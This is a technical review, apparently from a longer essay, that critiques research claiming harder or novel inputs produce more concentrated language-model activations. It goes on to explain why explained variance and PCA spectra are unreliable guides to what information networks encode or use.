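The main evidence for language models comes from Jin and colleagues, who examined the activation that the last layer produces for the final token of a prompt. Their main measure, Top-*k* Energy, is the share of the activation's squared length in its largest *k*% of coordinates. They also compute an effective rank,

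exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) / *d*, where *p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ² / Σ*h*².

This resembles the entropy effective rank of a collection, but it uses the coordinates of one activation instead of a spectrum, and it divides by the number of coordinates *d*. A value of 1 means that the squared length is spread perfectly evenly. The Hoyer measure is

(√*d* − ‖*h*‖₁ / ‖*h*‖₂) / (√*d* − 1),

where ‖*h*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and ‖*h*‖₂ is the length. It is 0 for a perfectly even activation and 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero.

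A further measure, the average absolute value of the coordinates, depends on length as well as concentration:

| Activation | Share in largest coordinate | Effective rank | Hoyer measure | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 25% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 75% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| (6, 2, 2, 2) | 75% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 3.00 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

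Jin and colleagues treat a low average absolute value as a sign of concentration, assuming that the activations being compared have similar lengths. When the lengths differ, this measure can rank activations incorrectly. For example, (3, 1, 1, 1) is more concentrated than (1, 1, 1, 1) but has a higher average absolute value.

A useful baseline is a vector pointing in a random direction in a high-dimensional space. Its coordinates are approximately normally distributed, so some are much larger than others by chance. The largest 5% of coordinates account for about 28% of the squared length, and the largest 10% account for about 44%. The effective rank is about 0.48 of the number of dimensions.

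### Four kinds of difficulty

Jin and colleagues made inputs harder in four ways:

| Kind of difficulty | What they varied | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | Five difficulty levels in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| More answer options | 10, 15 or 20 options for multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects | Qwen2.5-3B and four others |
| Contradictory context | A passage that states a fact correctly or with one term changed | Qwen2.5-3B and three larger models, up to about 70 billion parameters |
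| Longer context | Background text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens before the same question | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 1B |

In all four cases, the last layer's activation was on average more concentrated for the harder inputs. This held for nearly all of the 14 subjects, so it can't be due to a few unusual ones.

The differences can be small even when they are statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-3B, a contradictory passage raised the Top-5% Energy by 1.1 percentage points and the Hoyer measure by 0.038, with *p*-values below 10⁻²⁸.

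A related experiment asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the colour of the inside of a mango, among other questions, and varied the text that came first:

| Text before the question | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|
| A true sentence about a related subject, such as bananas | 57.2% |
| A true sentence about an unrelated subject | 58.2% |
| A false sentence about the related subject | 59.8% |
| One random word | 76.0% |

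These values are all far above the 28% expected for a random direction. The random word produced by far the most concentrated activation and is arguably the least natural of the four inputs.

The effective ranks reported with these results cannot be correct under the paper's formula. If 5% of the coordinates contain 57.2% of the squared length, the effective rank of an activation is at most about 0.35, and an average over varied activations must still be below 0.5, but the paper reports 0.67. The Top-5% figures may still be right, but the effective ranks were probably calculated with a different formula.

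### Averages and single problems

For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the correlation between accuracy and Top-10% Energy was −0.915. This correlation is between averages for five difficulty levels, so it doesn't show that concentration can indicate how difficult a single problem is.

In DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty scores, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.130 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.271 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in concentration that difficulty accounts for, which is about 2% in the 3B model and 7% in the 1.5B model.

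Even when difficulty correlates this weakly with concentration on single problems, it can correlate very strongly with the average concentration at each level. Suppose average concentration rises by 1 unit per difficulty level over five equally common levels, and single problems scatter around their level's average with a standard deviation of 10.8. The correlation over single problems is then 0.13. With 1,000 problems per level, the averages scatter by only about 0.34, so their correlation with difficulty will usually be above 0.95.

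Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the signal can be weak or noisy for single inputs, but they use it to choose worked examples for a prompt. Their method selects examples that are similar to the question in both meaning and concentration. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500 with this method, compared with 75.2% with an existing method that does not use concentration. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could be due to chance.

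### The final layer and the predicted token

The effect occurs mostly in the last layers. When Jin and colleagues lengthened the context, the final layers diverged but the middle ones barely changed. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was −0.089, so harder problems tended to have slightly less concentrated activations. These results are evidence against the idea that networks generally represent difficult inputs more sparsely.

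Jin and colleagues suggest that the final layers adapt to difficulty because they combine the information needed for the answer. But the last layer's activation also determines the model's next token, so it may differ between easy and hard inputs only because the model predicts different tokens for them. Jin and colleagues don't report a comparison among inputs with the same predicted token.

This is a particular problem for the contradictory passages. The prompt printed for that task asks the model to judge whether the knowledge in a sentence is correct and to reply "True" or "False". A model that does this well will be about to produce "True" for one group and "False" for the other, so the difference in concentration could come from the answer word. Adding answer options creates a similar problem, because the model can then choose letters after J.

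The end of a mathematics prompt usually comes just before the opening words of the reply rather than the answer, and those words may vary with the problem's difficulty. If a model defaults to common tokens when its prediction is uncertain, the outlier coordinates that favour those tokens could make its activation more concentrated.

Prompt length is another possible cause. The experiments with longer contexts lengthen the prompt by design, and adding answer options lengthens it too. Jin and colleagues report no control for length in either case. But length can't explain all the results, because changing one term in a passage barely affects its length, and the prompt with a single random word was the shortest in its experiment but had the most concentrated activation.

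### Difficulty and novelty

MATH-500's difficulty levels don't measure how rarely similar problems occur in the training data. The problems come from a collection published in 2021, so models trained later may have seen both the hard and the easy ones.

To control what was familiar to the models, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and some facts followed from others by rules. For example, if *x* is a child of *y* and *y* is a child of *z*, then *x* is a grandchild of *z*. The training data used meaningless codes for the entities and relations, and the models learned to complete the coded form of facts such as "*x*, grandchild of, …".

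One of the three sets of test facts came from the training data. The other two contained facts that were absent from the training data but followed from it, by rules with at least three steps in one set and by rules with one or two steps in the other. The main results label the facts from long rules as in-distribution and those from short rules as OOD, but the appendix describes both as OOD.

The table gives the Top-5% Energy in percent:

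| Parameters | Training steps | Training facts | Unseen, long rules | Unseen, short rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 2,500 | 26.11 | 26.03 | 26.26 |
| 0.04 billion | 2,000 | 25.96 | 25.94 | 26.06 |
| 0.17 billion | 2,500 | 27.64 | 27.58 | 27.76 |
| 1.34 billion | 1,500 | 30.28 | 30.54 | 30.84 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,000 | 30.00 | 30.23 | 30.55 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,500 | 29.60 | 29.75 | 30.11 |

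Only the largest model showed the expected order, with activations least concentrated on the training facts and most concentrated on the short-rule facts. This model's accuracy at 2,500 steps was 81% on the training facts, 63% on the long-rule facts and 38% on the short-rule facts. In the smaller models, activations were also most concentrated on the short-rule facts, but by at most 0.15 points over the training facts. They were slightly less concentrated on the long-rule facts than on the training facts. Jin and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear trend to the smaller models' limited capacity.

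Even in the largest model, novelty explains at most part of the gap between the short-rule facts and the training facts. At 2,500 steps, the long-rule facts were 0.15 points more concentrated than the training facts, and the short-rule facts were 0.36 points more concentrated than the long-rule facts. More than half of the gap is therefore between two sets that were both absent from training. The same is true at 1,500 and 2,000 steps.

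The two unseen sets differ in ambiguity. Short rules are easier to satisfy, so several answers often fit; for example, a person can be the grandchild of four people. Jin and colleagues give this as the reason the short-rule facts are harder. The higher concentration may therefore reflect competition between plausible answers, which can also occur with familiar inputs.

All these values are also close to the 28% expected for a random direction. The difference between 29.60% and 30.11% is a slight change in a vector that looks nearly random, so it is misleading to say the network relies on a few active coordinates.

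### Two phases of training

Jin and colleagues also followed the largest model for 5,000 steps, using a fixed set of training examples. Top-5% Energy began at about 27.5% and peaked at nearly 32% after about 1,300 steps, while accuracy rose from around 10% to over 60%. Top-5% Energy then fell to about 27.8% by the end, when accuracy was roughly 75%.

They interpret the rise as the network selecting useful features, and the fall as the network spreading what it has learned over more coordinates. A novel input would not have gone through the second process, so its activation would stay concentrated.

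If this were right, the gap between training facts and unseen facts should widen during the second phase. But training spread out the activations of unseen facts just as much. Between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 points for the training facts, 0.79 for the unseen long-rule facts and 0.73 for the unseen short-rule facts.

The mathematical argument for the two phases has further problems. It uses a simplified model and tracks *N*, a smoothed version of the average absolute value of the coordinates over the training set. For the early phase, it shows that

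d*N*/d*t* ≤ −*λ*(*N* − *ε*) + *B*₀,

where *λ* is the strength of weight decay, *ε* is a small smoothing constant and *B*₀ limits the effect of everything else. *N* must therefore fall whenever it is above *ε* + *B*₀/*λ*. The weaker the weight decay, the higher this threshold, and with no weight decay the argument guarantees nothing. Jin and colleagues trained their own small transformers without weight decay, so this part of the theory doesn't explain the rise in concentration they observed.

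The choice of *N* is also a problem because weight decay in the simplified model shrinks all coordinates of an activation by the same factor, which lowers *N* but leaves Top-*k* Energy unchanged. The argument could therefore be correct without predicting any change in concentration.

For the later phase, the theory assumes that a share *ρ* of the *n* training examples stays hard and that the loss pushes their largest coordinates outward. Together, the theorem's conditions also require the model to give wrong answers a total probability below (*ρ*/*n*)² on each of the other, easy examples. If 100 of 1,000 examples are hard, this limit is one in a hundred million.

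The growth guaranteed by the theorem also comes from the hard examples, whereas Jin and colleagues' interpretation requires it to come from the familiar ones. The theorem gives separate conditions for a fall and for a rise in *N*, and Jin and colleagues note that it does not prove a complete fall and rise.

### Why coordinates are not features

Jin and colleagues conclude that harder inputs make a model rely on a more concentrated set of features. That conclusion requires the coordinates to correspond to features, because concentration depends on the choice of axes. Their measurements do not test this correspondence. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) each lie along one direction, but the largest coordinate accounts for 100% of the squared length in the first and 25% in the second.

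An activation with more features can even be more concentrated. Suppose a network encodes four features along these perpendicular directions:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)
- (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

An input with only one of the features has an activation spread evenly over all four coordinates. An input with all four features at equal strength has the activation (2, 0, 0, 0), which lies entirely in one coordinate. The input with four features is therefore sparser by Top-*k* Energy. To count features, researchers would have to identify the feature directions and measure the activation along them.

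### Why coordinates are not arbitrary either

If the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream had no special role, Top-*k* Energy would stay close to its value for a random direction. The residual stream is a shared vector that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Layers do this through weight matrices that can combine the coordinates in any way, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give a network with the same outputs. Researchers had therefore expected features to lie in directions unrelated to the coordinates.

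Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether the coordinates have a special role in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured the kurtosis of each activation's coordinates, which is high if a few values are extreme compared with the rest. It should be about 3 if the activation is a sum of features in random directions. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. So the coordinates have a special role in this model, and concentration over them can carry information about how the network works.

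The extreme values appear to come from training. Elhage and colleagues changed the network's normalisation step to no longer depend on the coordinates, but the extreme values remained. They also adjusted a trained model's weights to rotate its residual stream, and this hardly affected its predictions, so rounding errors in particular coordinates were not important to how it ran.

They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models predicted text as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values appeared inside the layers instead.

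Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the special role of the stored coordinates to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so treats those coordinates differently from other directions. They did not rule out other causes. If they are right, this role is largely a side effect of training, and a large coordinate need not correspond to a feature.

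The results from Elhage and colleagues also count against the claim by Jin and colleagues that concentration helps a model reason reliably about unfamiliar inputs. Models trained with rotations had no unusual concentration in their residual streams, yet they predicted text as well as models trained without rotations. However, this comparison used average performance on ordinary text, so concentration might still matter for difficult inputs.

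## What explained variance says about where information is

Suppose a study avoids the sampling and centring errors described earlier and measures two spectra exactly. At one layer, 40 principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance for familiar inputs, and 20 for novel inputs. By this measure, the variance for novel inputs is concentrated in fewer directions. The spectrum does not show that the network holds less information about novel inputs, represents fewer of their features, or relies on fewer directions to process them.

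### Variance and information

The information that a direction carries about a signal depends on how large the signal is relative to the noise. If both follow normal distributions, with variances *S* and *N*, a reading along the direction provides

½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Two directions might compare as follows:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
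|---|---|---|
| Signal variance | 100 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 100 | 0.01 |
| Share of the signal variance | 99% | 1% |
| Share of the total variance | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Information about the signal | 0.5 bits | 3.3 bits |

PCA ranks A first, and even a 99% threshold would discard B, which carries more than six times as much information.

A trained network normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same input, so it has no random noise. But when a researcher is looking for one property, everything else that moves the activation along the same direction acts as noise. For example, the activation along one direction might depend mainly on a photograph's brightness and only slightly on whether the photograph shows a dog. The activation along another direction might have much less variance but change only for dogs, and that direction would then be better for detecting them.

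Brains do have random noise, and Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, separated it from the signal. They used brain scans of people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs, most of them more than once. They counted only variation that recurred when the same person saw the same image again, and measured it on images they had not used to find the components. They found reliable variance across nearly four orders of magnitude of component rank, falling as a power of the rank.

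In one person, each component's variance was roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.6, although the exponent depends on how it is estimated. At that rate, the first 100 of 10,000 components would account for about 96% of the variance, but the other 9,900 would still contain small, reliable signals about the images. A variance threshold that excluded those components would remove real information, though trained networks may differ from brains in this respect.

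### Rescaling without changing the function

In a ReLU network, the variance along a direction can change while the network still computes the same function. If we double a neuron's incoming weights and its bias, its output doubles for every input, so the variance of its output quadruples. If we also halve its outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same signal as before.

Such a change can reverse a comparison of spread. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose outputs are uncorrelated in both sets of inputs:

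| | Variances, familiar set | Participation ratio | Variances, novel set | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4 and 1 | 1.47 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 |
| Second neuron's output doubled | 4 and 4 | 2.00 | 1 and 4 | 1.47 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, and their activations contain the same information, but the novel set is wider in one network and narrower in the other.

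Training partly constrains these scales. Weight decay, for example, favours similar sizes for a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A difference in spread can therefore describe how a particular network arranges its activations, but it does not measure how much the network encodes about the inputs.

### Counting features from a spectrum

Even when the variances are equal and there is no noise, they don't reveal the number of features. Consider a layer with 100 coordinates that represents the position of an object. For each input, the coordinate for the object's position is 10 and the others are 0, and all 100 positions are equally likely. The coordinates always add up to 10, so the activations vary along only 99 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The activation vector for one input carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

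Suppose another layer represents 99 unrelated yes-or-no features along 99 perpendicular directions, with a value of +1 or −1 on each. It also has 99 variances of 1, so every spectrum-based measure gives the same result for both layers, even though an activation in this one carries 99 bits.

The same fall in spread can therefore mean very different things:

| Layer | Change in the novel set | Participation ratio | Information lost |
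|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one object | The object occurs in only 20 of the 100 positions | 99 to 19 | 2.3 bits |
| Unrelated features | Only 19 of the 99 features vary | 99 to 19 | 80 bits |

In the first row, the network still represents the same variable in the same way. The novel inputs just include fewer of its values.

Whether position counts as one feature or 100 depends on the definition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature with several dimensions as reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude can be statistically independent, and dog breeds can be never active together if each breed has its own direction. By this definition, the position code is reducible because it splits into features that are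 never active together.

The components also need not line up with the features. In the layer with 99 unrelated features, all the variances are equal, so PCA cannot distinguish the feature directions from any rotation of them. Hope, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, tested how often components match real sources of variation when the variances and other conditions differ. They simulated data sets with 100 measured variables that depended on 2, 5 or 10 known sources. They counted a component as a match if it correlated with one source significantly more strongly than with any other source, and more strongly than any other component did with that source.

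On average, components succeeded 57.9% of the time with 2 sources, 34.9% with 5 and 19.8% with 10. These averages include simulations that broke PCA's assumptions, such as those with correlated sources, and results were excellent under the best conditions. However, how much variance a component explained did not reliably predict whether it matched a source.

PCA has similar difficulties with image filters. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built artificial filters that respond to edges and differ in frequency, angle and phase (the order of dark and light). PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and does not require them to be perpendicular, recovered all three properties. They judged this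 by looking at images generated for points along each component, so the comparison is partly subjective.

### Circular features and superposition

One variable can also need two directions because its values form a circle. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. On a straight line, Sunday would be far from Monday. The participation ratio is 2, as it is for any points evenly spaced around a circle, although the seven points represent a single variable.

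Engels and colleagues also found circles that represent the months of the year, and they report evidence from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. A researcher who treated a circle's two directions as separate features would misunderstand how the models do this arithmetic.

To find the circles, they grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on each reconstruction rather than on the whole activations. Even within a group, the circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, which does not identify the day or month.

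The superposition hypothesis, proposed in 2022, presents a more serious problem for counting features. It holds that a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. The network then assigns the features directions that are nearly perpendicular, and tolerates some interference between them. In the version that Engels and colleagues restate, an activation is a sum

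*h* = Σ *fᵢvᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, usually zero, and the unit vectors *vᵢ* have only small dot products with one another. Their own version replaces some of the single directions with small subspaces, to allow for circles.

PCA cannot count features that outnumber the dimensions they occupy. For example, if three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, and exactly one is active at a time, equally often and equally strongly, the activations have equal variance along both principal components. Four, five or fifty evenly spaced directions would give the same spectrum, apart from its overall scale.

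A layer with 100 coordinates can have at most 100 nonzero variances, even if it represents 1,000 features. Suppose these features are rarely and independently active, and their directions are spread evenly, so the participation ratio is 100. If novel inputs activate only 200 of the features, and those directions are also spread evenly, the ratio remains 100 even though the network is using a fifth as many features.

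### Equal use, unequal variance

In experiments, one feature can have ten times the variance of another that is equally important for the task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to output two properties of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The network learned to output both perfectly on new lists.

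In the last hidden layer, the two properties have the same role, because the final weights turn each into one yes-or-no answer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, predicted the activations from the value of each property. These predictions explained over 50% of the variance for the easy property and about 5% for the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters that correspond entirely to the easy property.

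The network encodes the hard property, even though this plot alone would suggest otherwise. The 2024 study tested this by keeping only the leading components and checking the network's answers. With two components, the answers were still perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one. Answers on the hard property rose above chance only when the study kept at least four components. Removing the leading components instead harmed answers on the hard property less than answers on the easy one.

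Lampinen and colleagues also moved activations along each property's direction, which they calculated from the difference between activations for inputs with and without the property. A large enough movement along either direction reversed the network's answer about that property on every test list. It didn't change the answers about the other property, except when the movement along the hard property's direction was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller movement, so the network was more sensitive to the direction with less variance. This resembles the rescaled neuron, whose larger output is offset by smaller outgoing weights.

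The gap has several causes. Networks usually learn easy properties first, and properties learned first tend to receive more variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard property can also have several codes, which divide its variance among more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and counted all the variation due to that property's four entries, instead of only the variation due to the odd-or-even answer.

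Explained variance also depends on how common a property is. Properties present in 10% of the lists explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to common properties being learned earlier, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a property shifts the activation by a fixed distance and is present in a share *p* of the inputs, the variance it produces is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for 10% and 0.25 for 50%.

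This can easily distort a comparison with novel inputs. A property present in half the familiar inputs but only 2% of the novel ones would have about one-thirteenth as much variance in the novel set. PCA on the novel set might rank it too low to keep, even though the network represents it the same way in both sets.

Features with low variance are not always difficult. In residual networks trained on images of single objects, shape had more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour sooner. Difficult features also had slightly more variance than easy ones in some small networks trained with the Adam algorithm and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

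These experiments may explain why Friedman and colleagues' reduced models of nested brackets failed on new patterns. Lampinen and colleagues propose that the harder patterns require more complex features, which have too little variance to be among the components that the reduced models keep. Friedman and colleagues had also suggested low variance as a possible cause. But the network that output two properties was tested only on familiar kinds of lists, so the experiment shows only that this explanation is possible.

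### High variance without an effect

The opposite error is to assume that the leading components must matter. Consider a small network that squares the whole numbers from −2 to 2. It has four ReLU neurons, which compute

ReLU(*x*), ReLU(−*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(−*x* − 1),

and it adds their outputs with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. For *x* = −2, the neurons give 0, 2, 0 and 1, so the output is 2 + 2 = 4. If all five numbers are equally common, the principal components of the four neurons are:

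| Component | Share of activation variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72.9% | 0% |
| Second | 23.7% | 97.9% |
| Third | 2.1% | 0% |
| Fourth | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The first component distinguishes positive numbers from negative ones, but a number's sign doesn't affect its square. If we replace every activation's position along this component with the average position, the outputs stay the same. If we instead keep only this component, the network retains 72.9% of its activation variance but outputs 2, the average of the five squares, for every number.

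The network needs several neurons to approximate a curve with straight pieces, and these neurons vary in ways the next layer doesn't use. Larger networks also approximate curved functions, so their activations probably contain a lot of this unused variation.

Image classifiers can have directions in their last hidden layer that don't affect the predicted probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 11. If the final layer's weights turn movement along some direction into an equal increase in every score, that movement doesn't change the probabilities.

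In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) located this direction in a 50-layer ImageNet network. They found that it aligned with many high-variance principal components of the training activations, most strongly with the first. The alignment is not perfect, so the first component may still have some effect on the probabilities. But a researcher could not have predicted from the component's variance that it lies close to a direction that has no effect on them.

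This also affected the detection of novel images. Zöngür and colleagues tested a detector that compares the part of an activation outside the leading 512 components with the same part of the training activations. They modified PCA so that the direction with no effect on the predicted probabilities fell outside those components. On novel images far from the training classes, the detector's probability of correctly ranking a novel image against a familiar one rose from 0.716 to 0.906. On images close to the training classes, it rose only from 0.641 to 0.657.

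The network also has 2,048 coordinates in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 perpendicular directions have no effect on any score. Activations still vary along these directions. Zöngür and colleagues split each activation into two parts of about equal length, one with a strong effect on the scores and one with little or none. For distant novel images, the detector reached 0.927 with the weak part and 0.763 with the strong part. For close ones, the strong part was slightly better, at 0.702 compared with 0.675. Directions that the classifier hardly uses can therefore contain clear evidence that an image is novel.

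### When the leading components are enough

In some layers, the leading components contain nearly everything needed for the task. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied an 18-layer network that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They projected the activations from each of its eight blocks onto the leading components and trained three simple classifiers on the result: one that used the nearest training images, one that used the nearest class average, and a support vector machine that separated classes with flat boundaries.

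In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for each classifier to reach 90% of its best accuracy. But those components explained only 20–40% of the variance, so a 90% variance threshold would keep many directions that are not needed to reach that accuracy.

In the early blocks, by contrast, the first two classifiers did best with about 100 components, while the support vector machine kept improving as Harley and colleagues added more, up to the full set. The low-variance components therefore contained information about the classes. These classifiers were trained on the activations, so their results do not show which components the original network uses.

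Lampinen and colleagues likewise defend the study of strong signals, because the easy property in their experiments affects the network's answers. They also warn against ignoring variance altogether. Their network has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers. Giving every component equal weight would let the other, irrelevant directions dominate the analysis.

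A spectrum is therefore a reasonable starting point, but we need further tests to establish what the components contain and do. Three such tests suit the hypothetical study in which familiar inputs needed 40 components and novel inputs needed 20.

### Decoding from low-variance components

The researchers discard the 20 leading components of the novel set. They then train a linear classifier to recognise the novel classes from the remaining components and test it on new inputs. If the classifier performs well, the last 10% of the variance contains information about the classes, so the smaller number of components does not show that the network has lost that information. The researchers should repeat the test on the familiar set, using the same numbers of inputs and classes and giving the classifier the same number of components.

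A classifier with many inputs can find accidental patterns, so the test also needs a control with shuffled labels. An untrained network is another useful control. In the experiment with two properties, a linear classifier could read the easy property from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before training. Successful decoding therefore doesn't mean that training created the representation or that later layers use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued the information that classifiers could extract from activations. They caution that researchers must consider carefully what the presence of information implies.

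Failing to decode information also doesn't show that it is absent. The 32 entries of each list determine the hard property completely, but no linear classifier can read it reliably from them. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that is correct once decrypted. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, so trained networks are unlikely to resemble it closely, but it shows that a system can compute with information that no simple classifier could find.

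### Removing components and measuring the loss

Researchers can test whether the network uses the low-variance components by removing them and running the later layers on what remains. To remove them, they replace each activation's coordinates along those components with the average for its own set, familiar or novel. Using the familiar average for the novel set would also shift the whole novel set, and that shift alone could change the outputs.

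Accuracy isn't always a suitable measure of the loss, because an input from a new class has no correct answer among the network's outputs. The researchers can instead count how many predictions stay the same. Two studies with the same spectra might get these results:

| | Components kept | Predictions unchanged, study 1 | Predictions unchanged, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 40 | 98% | 98% |
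| Novel inputs | 20 | 97% | 60% |

In the first study, 20 components are nearly enough to reproduce the network's predictions for novel inputs, which supports the claim that it needs fewer directions for them. In the second, the network depends heavily on the novel set's low-variance components. If it took 70 components to keep 97% of the novel predictions the same, the novel inputs would vary over fewer directions by the 90% measure, but the network would need more directions to determine its output.

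Researchers should also remove random directions with the same total variance, to check that the loss of performance is specific to the chosen components. A large change can push the later layers' inputs into regions that did not occur in training, and the outputs may fail even if the removed directions carried no useful information.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If two components carry the same signal, removing either one may have no effect even though the network uses both, so researchers should also remove components in groups. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can hide the contribution of others. They also point out that researchers usually choose what to alter with tools such as PCA, so a successful intervention can confirm that a direction matters without showing that they have found every important direction.

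### Comparing components with gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation gives the direction in which a small change increases that output fastest. It takes into account the later layers, which PCA on the activations ignores. If *g* is the gradient, *vᵢ* the *i*-th component and λᵢ its variance, the component's contribution to the variance of the output is approximately

λᵢ(*g* · *vᵢ*)².

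A component therefore contributes only if it has both variance and influence. The formula is exact when the output is a linear function of the activations, as in the squaring network. There, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every number, and the formula gives the shares of output variance in the table above.

In larger networks, the gradient changes from input to input, so researchers must average over each set. The result also depends on which output they differentiate. When a two-class classifier gives one class a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that probability is about 25 times smaller than at 0.5, all else being equal. Familiar inputs usually have more confident predictions, so every component would seem to matter less for them. Using differences between class scores avoids this problem. Unlike a single class score, these differences also give no weight to the direction that raises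 all scores equally.

In the hypothetical study, the researchers would calculate these contributions for both sets and check whether the components missing from the novel set influenced the familiar outputs. They might not, as the squaring network shows. Explaining 90% of its activation variance takes two components for the numbers from −2 to 2, but only one for a collection that contains just 0, 1 and 2. Yet the outputs for the second collection are just as accurate and vary slightly more, with a variance of 2.89 rather than 2.80. The smaller collection lacks the difference between positive and negative numbers, which accounted for most of the activation variance in the first collection but never affected the output.
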